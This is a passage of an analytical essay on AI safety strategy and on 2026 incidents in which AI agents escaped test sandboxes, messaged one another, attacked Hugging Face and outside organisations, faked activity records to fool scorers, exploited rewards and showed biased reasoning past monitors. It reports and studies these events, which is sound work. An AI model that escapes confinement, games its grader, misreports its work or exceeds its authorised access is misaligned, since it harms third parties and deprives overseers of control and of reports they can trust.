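The framework separates what people can change, such as how much they invest in detecting deceptive systems, from what they can't, such as how easily training produces those systems. Carlsmith also includes a civilisation's general health, which he calls backdrop capacity, because a country with poor institutions will probably be worse at all three tasks.

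A company's "safety range" is hard to determine, because the most powerful system it could handle if every employee followed the best known methods may be well beyond what it can handle in practice, when staff are tired and working to a launch date. A developer that bases its decisions on the ideal case will overestimate how far it can safely go.

### Putting AI to work on safety

Carlsmith wants people to use AI labour to strengthen all three factors. AI systems could do alignment research, watch other AI systems for misconduct and find security holes before attackers do. They could improve risk evaluation by designing tests and making forecasts. They could support restraint by developing ways to inspect data centres without revealing secrets, and by helping governments draft and enforce agreements.

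He thinks this is necessary because companies will certainly use AI to speed up work on capabilities. Suppose a developer's frontier is 10 points below the limit of its safety range. Without help from AI, the frontier rises by 10 points a year and the limit by 5. The table shows how long the margin lasts under different assumptions.

| Effect of AI labour | Frontier rises per year | Limit rises per year | Margin lasts |
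|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 years |
| Doubles both rates | 20 | 10 | 1 year |
| Doubles only capability progress | 20 | 5 | 8 months |
| Doubles capability progress, quadruples safety progress | 20 | 20 | indefinitely |

Even if AI speeds up safety and capability work equally, the developer uses up its safety margin twice as fast. To prevent this, AI has to help safety work more than capability work, or someone has to slow frontier development. If the lag argument is right, capability work will probably benefit more, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model is honest.

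Carlsmith hopes for a period in which AI systems can help greatly with safety but, given sensible precautions, still can't overpower people. He thinks this would be a good time to slow down as much as people can, because a month of delay then would allow much more safety research than a month of delay today. But the period might be very short or not exist. A company that planned to race to this period and then slow down would also need the discipline to stop when its advantage was greatest. Earlier pauses could at least give companies and governments some practice.

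The plan could fail even if developers got their timing right. People might not be able to tell good safety research from bad. For example, an AI system might offer a theory of how neural networks form goals that correctly predicts a hundred experiments but is wrong about the one case that matters. A system with its own aims might also do excellent research on capabilities but deliberately mediocre research on safety, and its developers might conclude that safety is the harder subject. A system skilled enough to find weaknesses in a company's security could also use them to escape.

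*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's later essay on these problems, suggests a partial answer to the first, which is to start with AI systems that do experimental work and have them test and improve the methods for evaluating other research. Experiments give feedback, so this approach would use the work AI does best to strengthen the checks on the work it does less well. One experiment might be to plant known errors in research papers and measure how many each review method finds. Such tests would be less informative about errors that nobody knows how to plant.

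Some critics think Carlsmith's plan to use AI for alignment research is in the wrong order, since people need to solve alignment before they can trust AI to help. I. J. Good's plan to ask an ultraintelligent machine how to control it had this flaw. Carlsmith's is better because it does not depend on full trust. A company can use work from a system it distrusts if it limits what the system can do and checks the results, as a bank employs cashiers without assuming they are all honest. This becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than the people checking it.

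Others would rely on enhanced human researchers instead. Carlsmith warns that human motives are not automatically safe either. People feel comfortable with one another largely because no individual can overpower everyone else, and a greatly enhanced person might be able to.

He also thinks AI can help with restraint only up to a point. If governments could already arrange a pause but don't want one, better inspection technology won't change their minds.

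### AI systems that advise people to stop

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai proposed making AI systems good enough at strategy to recognise when further recursive self-improvement is too dangerous. They might see that neither they nor their developers understand alignment or philosophy well enough to continue safely. They could then try to change people's minds by explaining this, and help them arrange a global pause.

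He had put his hopes in philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions with no agreed method of solution, such as what people should value. AI systems that were both aligned and good at philosophy could help people align later systems and make the other decisions well. He came to think this might be too difficult. Feedback on strategic competence is also scarce, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is. Strategic competence also builds on lower-level skills that are easier to train. For instance, a developer can score how well a model schedules a project, then how well it manages a simulated company, and hope that some of the skill carries over to larger decisions.

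David Manheim proposed that AI systems should refuse to work on capabilities research. Wei Dai objected that the systems might not be wise enough to refuse, just as many human researchers aren't, and that a company would treat a refusal as a fault and train it away. A company has less reason to retrain an AI that gives advice but leaves the decision to people.

The plan assumes that AI systems near human level are already aligned, and Wei Dai acknowledged that it could backfire if they weren't. A misaligned system could use its better grasp of strategy to take over. Suppose strategic training would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if the system is aligned and lower it by 10 points if it isn't. The training is then worthwhile only if the system has more than a one-in-three chance of being aligned. A developer can't easily know how likely its system is to be aligned,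 for the reasons Karnofsky gave.

A participant in the discussion described a worse possibility, in which a moderately misaligned system has good enough strategic judgement to see the danger of building a successor it can't control. It could then work out how to control the successor, as Agent-4 does in one ending of *AI 2027*, and so protect its own aims without making people any safer.

Another objection was that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world, and an AI system that agreed with them would be one more voice. The participant who raised this objection thought the main difference was that AI would have much more influence at some stage. But he expected AI systems to succeed in refusing to improve themselves mostly if they had already taken over.

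This objection applies to some decisions more than others. An executive who thinks the danger is real but fears a rival doesn't need an adviser to explain the danger. The six members of OpenBrain's committee who voted to continue did not believe in the danger, and a trusted analysis might have changed two of their votes. Good advice could also help rival governments coordinate, if each could consult a system it trusted and knew that the others had received the same answer. One participant hoped that a reasonably intelligent and impartial system might find cooperative strategies that nobody had thought of.

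Companies might also make their models' advice unreliable. If a model keeps warning that its developer should stop, the developer may train it to be less alarming. After several rounds of this, the model could sincerely underestimate the danger, which would make its reassurance worthless. One participant worried that such training might work. A company could reduce this risk by letting outsiders compare a model's advice before and after each change in its training.

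Another participant in the discussion expected strategic competence to improve along with general ability, whether or not anyone worked on it. In that case, the neglected task is to give groups shared ways of checking AI systems' claims. That requires independent validation, audits and new institutions, which companies have little reason to build by default. MacAskill and Moorhouse's tools for collective decision-making would serve a similar purpose. Such tools may also be safer than training one system to excel at strategy. A program that traces each claim in a report to its evidence helps governments argue more productively and gives a misaligned system fewer new skills than strategic training would. The drawback is that institutions take years to earn trust.

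### Evidence on the gap

Several tests show AI does better when a task is clearly defined. OpenAI's FrontierScience test of December 2025 had Olympiad questions with a single correct answer and research problems that a grader scored out of ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reported that GPT-5.2, then the best model, scored 77 percent on the first set and 25 percent on the second. But the research problems were longer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Giving the model more time to think added 9.5 percentage points on the Olympiad questions and 7 on the research problems, which suggests both abilities can improve together.

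Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgement or learning a style from examples.

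The individual mistakes are more informative than the average scores. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher could also set the limit too low, but a good one would become suspicious when more than a fifth of the results came back empty. Hong and colleagues also noted that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 percent of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

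In November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard, although they lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. But when they asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information for the graphic to be clear.

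This contrast fits the lag argument but does not establish it. The argument depends on judgement improving more slowly than other abilities, not just being worse today, and Epoch's results don't show how fast each is improving.

OpenAI's records of its own agents support the argument less clearly. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the agents succeeded at 72 percent of technical questions but only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. If the argument is right, agents should do poorly at designing evaluations, and METR found the same weakness. However, OpenAI's agents did even worse at writing the code that serves models to users, which a computer can test fairly easily, so a shortage of feedback is evidently not the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

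Anthropic's biology tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, come closer to showing a lag over time, because the amount of work a model could save nearly doubled between two models while the complaint about judgement stayed much the same. Teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult projects for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like previous models, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with little bearing on the problem and treating small variations on existing work as new.

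Such failures may become harder to notice as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* described a set of 91 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 percent of them. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by combining several sources. A manager can reject an unusable report at a glance, but might have to repeat much of the work to find out what a polished one left out.

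Experienced users disagree about the newest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He found it excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, and very good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, was much more impressed by a rival model, Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he called it "almost" AGI and saw judgement as well as cleverness in a video it made from one request. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public records from 201 local governments to produce its first newsletter. Whether the business earns the $20,000 a year he asked for will be better evidence of the model's judgement than the plan is.

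Nobody has a good test of the high-level strategy that Wei Dai has in mind. Epoch AI's closest attempt uses a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, which models play repeatedly so they can learn from their mistakes. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and even a rough classification gives 32 types of deck. Epoch AI found that the models tried very few. Some used the same type every time, newer models showed no clear sign of exploring more, and all struggled even with a detailed strategy guide. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of AI learning from experience in the game. Models from the autumn may do better, but a game with fixed rules that anyone can restart is far easier to learn from than a decision about whether to build superintelligence.

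## What tests, accidents and release decisions show about developers' judgement

In 2026, AI companies had to judge real systems under time pressure, and two later published detailed accounts of their mistakes. Many of the people involved knew the arguments about misaligned AI well, so the mistakes help show whether knowing about a danger is enough to avoid it.

### An audit score close to zero

Early in 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote an internal memo because he was nervous about the direction AI was taking. The models that companies had trained most heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and lied, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. A year later, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote that the memo had aged badly and that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever.

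His evidence came mainly from automated audits. One AI model receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the tested model could prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. Another model judges the result. Scores improved greatly between May and November 2025. Anthropic had added fairly simple training material to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own acts against the people it works for, as in the blackmail cases. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of agentic misalignment was "essentially 0".

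A model might get such a score by recognising the audit. Anthropic saw early signs of this and examined its models' internals to estimate how much it mattered. For Opus 4.5, staff removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice tests. The resulting model noticed fewer tests and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being watched, it should have misbehaved more. Leike concluded that test recognition played a fairly small part, at least in Anthropic's models.

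He expected current methods to work less well once researchers could no longer read and understand what their models did. He hoped that by then AI systems about as good as human alignment researchers would be doing much of the work. A commenter objected that human scientists catch errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake, with nobody independent to notice it.

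An audit also covers only the situations that someone thinks to try. In the accidents that came to light that summer, the models were trying to pass a test, not to prevent a shutdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they will need. During these tests it switches off some of the protections in customers' versions, because those protections would hide what a model can do. To keep the tests safe, it relied on isolated environments where the agents should have had no access to the internet and no contact with one another.

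From May 2026, agents in training and testing found flaws in software that their environments shared, and used these flaws to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. In July they did this again on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

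Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the work. But they had read a paper about the exercises and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on their search for solutions.

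The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon joined in, though some refused. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. These were small experiments, apparently intended to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Anyone investigating the agents would have had to rely on the same records.

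OpenAI had several chances to stop this, which the table takes from its own accounts.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what it meant |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
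| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared software, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The June alert is the most troubling because the monitoring tool worked and responders traced the activity to its source, but they still let the test continue.

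OpenAI also tested for dangerous abilities without safeguards that it used elsewhere. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tested version also lacked the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. In another experiment, these made a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems during the same exercises.

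OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It found that cheating had increased during the training of the main model involved, partly because some of it had earned rewards. It then began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

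The best of the changes may be a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test could continue unless somebody decided to stop it. Requiring a justification to continue should help when the evidence is ambiguous and everyone would like to finish the test.

The independent investigation does not settle how well OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The three investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind a small share of the attacking agents, to analyse most of it.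 They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had misled them, which is close to what Leike's commenter had feared.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside contractor had built the tests, and both it and Anthropic thought the environments had no internet connection. Claude's instructions included the same claim and described a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

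Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been wrong, "arguably reasonably", about where it was. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. Researchers had since restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they were shown, to see whether they would act differently.

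| Model | Explanation in July | What the later analysis added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It realised the target was real but treated it as part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It thought the internet was a simulation | It usually continued even when researchers made the simulation story less plausible |
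| Internal research model | It stopped when it realised the target was real | It continued in most of the repeated runs, so the original outcome may have been luck |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when doing so would have interfered with its task. It stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous proof. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and also found the models reckless, in that they kept trying to finish the task even when this could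 do harm.

The July explanation was also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, because a company can fix a setting much more easily than a model's tendencies. Anthropic deserves credit for testing its explanation and publishing the correction, but it had offered reassurance before running the experiments that could have disproved it.

Anthropic had also missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation of all four cases.

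Such events are easy to miss because they are rare, occurring here in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Nobody had tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Leike's result may still be accurate for what it measured. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that Claude had aims beyond its task or tried to hide what it did. But a model can do great harm while pursuing only its assigned task, and a score of nearly zero for one kind of misbehaviour is little evidence about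 another kind.

The configuration error doesn't explain everything either. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test where evaluators had deliberately given it access.

### Where the recklessness might have come from

Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating were partly responsible. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use. People at OpenAI also disbelieved a correct warning in June.

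To test its suspicion, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and interfered with its own scoring. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several released Anthropic models. The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they did so in Mythos 5, where Anthropic found no single cause for it.

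The company now tries to block escape attempts as they happen, states in every test what a model may and may not attack, and asks its contractors to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It has also recreated the conditions of the incidents to test new models. In one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in about 30 percent, a large improvement but still a very high rate. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not show what they would do on the real internet.

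One of the new safeguards Anthropic tested was a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions directly, caught the incident.

### Bostrom's pivot point and the events of 2026

In these cases, the agents broke rules while people could still stop them, and mostly described what they were doing in reasoning that staff could read, so none was a treacherous turn. Goertzel and Garfinkel had expected weaker systems to reveal such problems before stronger ones made them catastrophic, and so far they have been right. Developers now have thousands of real transcripts to study and have used them to change their training and tests.

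The events do resemble Bostrom's story in another respect, because a practice that was sensible at first later became dangerous. Testing models with fewer safeguards inside an isolated environment showed what they could do, and weak models could not get out. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 hacking exercises. As models improved, this practice placed the fewest restraints on the models that were best at hacking, and it depended on barriers they were learning to defeat. This was a small pivot point in the developers' own methods, and it involved no deception by the AI.

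Unlike the developers in Bostrom's story, OpenAI had evidence that its approach was failing, starting about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This supports concerns about developers' judgement, because more warning would not have helped much if staff had interpreted it the same way.

Accidents may also go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. The January incident stayed in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face did detect the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Gradual progress gave developers a chance to learn from survivable accidents, but they learned from several of these only because another company had disclosed its own.

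### Rewards or beliefs

In September, Paul Christiano, long known for arguing that takeoff would be gradual, concluded from these events that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the same month. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself.

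In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thought the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take control of everything.

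The agents' behaviour fits this explanation well. They spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined, and some studied how to fake the records it might read. This was the danger in Karnofsky's story, in which training removed only the misconduct that trainers caught. But there is also evidence that training can help. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, even on a test it had kept out of the training. In January, Leike left open whether such gains would last as models become better at hiding misconduct.

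Christiano's probabilities are better evidence of the direction in which his view moved than of the size of the risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that he saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years, and roughly a 50 percent risk if companies developed AI as fast as they could. He expected the real risk to be much lower than 50 percent because companies would not go that fast, and he said that any number was a subjective opinion. In September he had given a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years and 4 percent within one.

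In a conversation covered in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong and respond properly. He therefore joined those who want companies to slow down now. His doubts about institutions are compatible with expecting plenty of warning, as he did in 2018.

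In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build a superintelligence and that their obsession with it makes them careless. Millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, he wrote, but OpenAI removed the restrictions, added dangerous features and ran large numbers of agents behind poor barriers. He believed it did so because it saw the hacking test as a milestone towards superintelligence. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

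Newport's first claim is hard to defend after the advances of 2026, but his criticism of the experiments does not depend on it. People who think they are in a race to build the most important technology in history have a motive to accept damage along the way. Accepting that damage would be a mistaken strategy in the ordinary sense, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

The evidence for the motive is weaker. Newport relied partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he acknowledged that OpenAI might also have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public. A company with no interest in superintelligence would still need to know whether the agents it sells can hack. A reader of his essay pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from tests, which suggests a weakness across the industry. At Anthropic, the immediate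 cause was a misunderstanding with a contractor.

Newport and Christiano disagree completely about where AI is heading, but both want someone to restrain the leading companies' experiments. A government could require proper isolation and monitoring during tests without deciding which of them is right about superintelligence.

### Restricting Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5's safeguards limited what most users could do with the technology by sending some requests to a weaker model.

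Anthropic had already shown some willingness to give up speed. It later disclosed that in February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, and it was exploiting a reward for honesty by filling its answers with disclaimers. In early April the company started a large effort to strengthen its security, partly because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-equipped thieves. It moved about 150 product engineers to this and related work and paused most new features.

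Critics questioned whether Mythos Preview was as exceptional as the restriction implied. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. The review reasonably corrects the more excited claims, but it doesn't make the restriction a mistake. If other developers were following the trend, they would reach the same level around November, so defenders had several months to repair their software, and the restriction could not have achieved much more than that. In August, OpenAI expected many other models, including ones with published weights, to match its own hacking ability soon.

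The June release depended on the safeguards. Later evidence suggests that they work fairly well, since Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, it did not know what Mythos 5 would do. It learned this roughly six weeks later, and only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search.

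Both release decisions dealt mainly with the danger that people would use a model to attack others. Anthropic had foreseen this and prepared for it with some care. It was less prepared for a model that would do harm simply to finish its work, a problem that a safeguard against hacking only partly covers. In a simulated business, Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described it as unethical.
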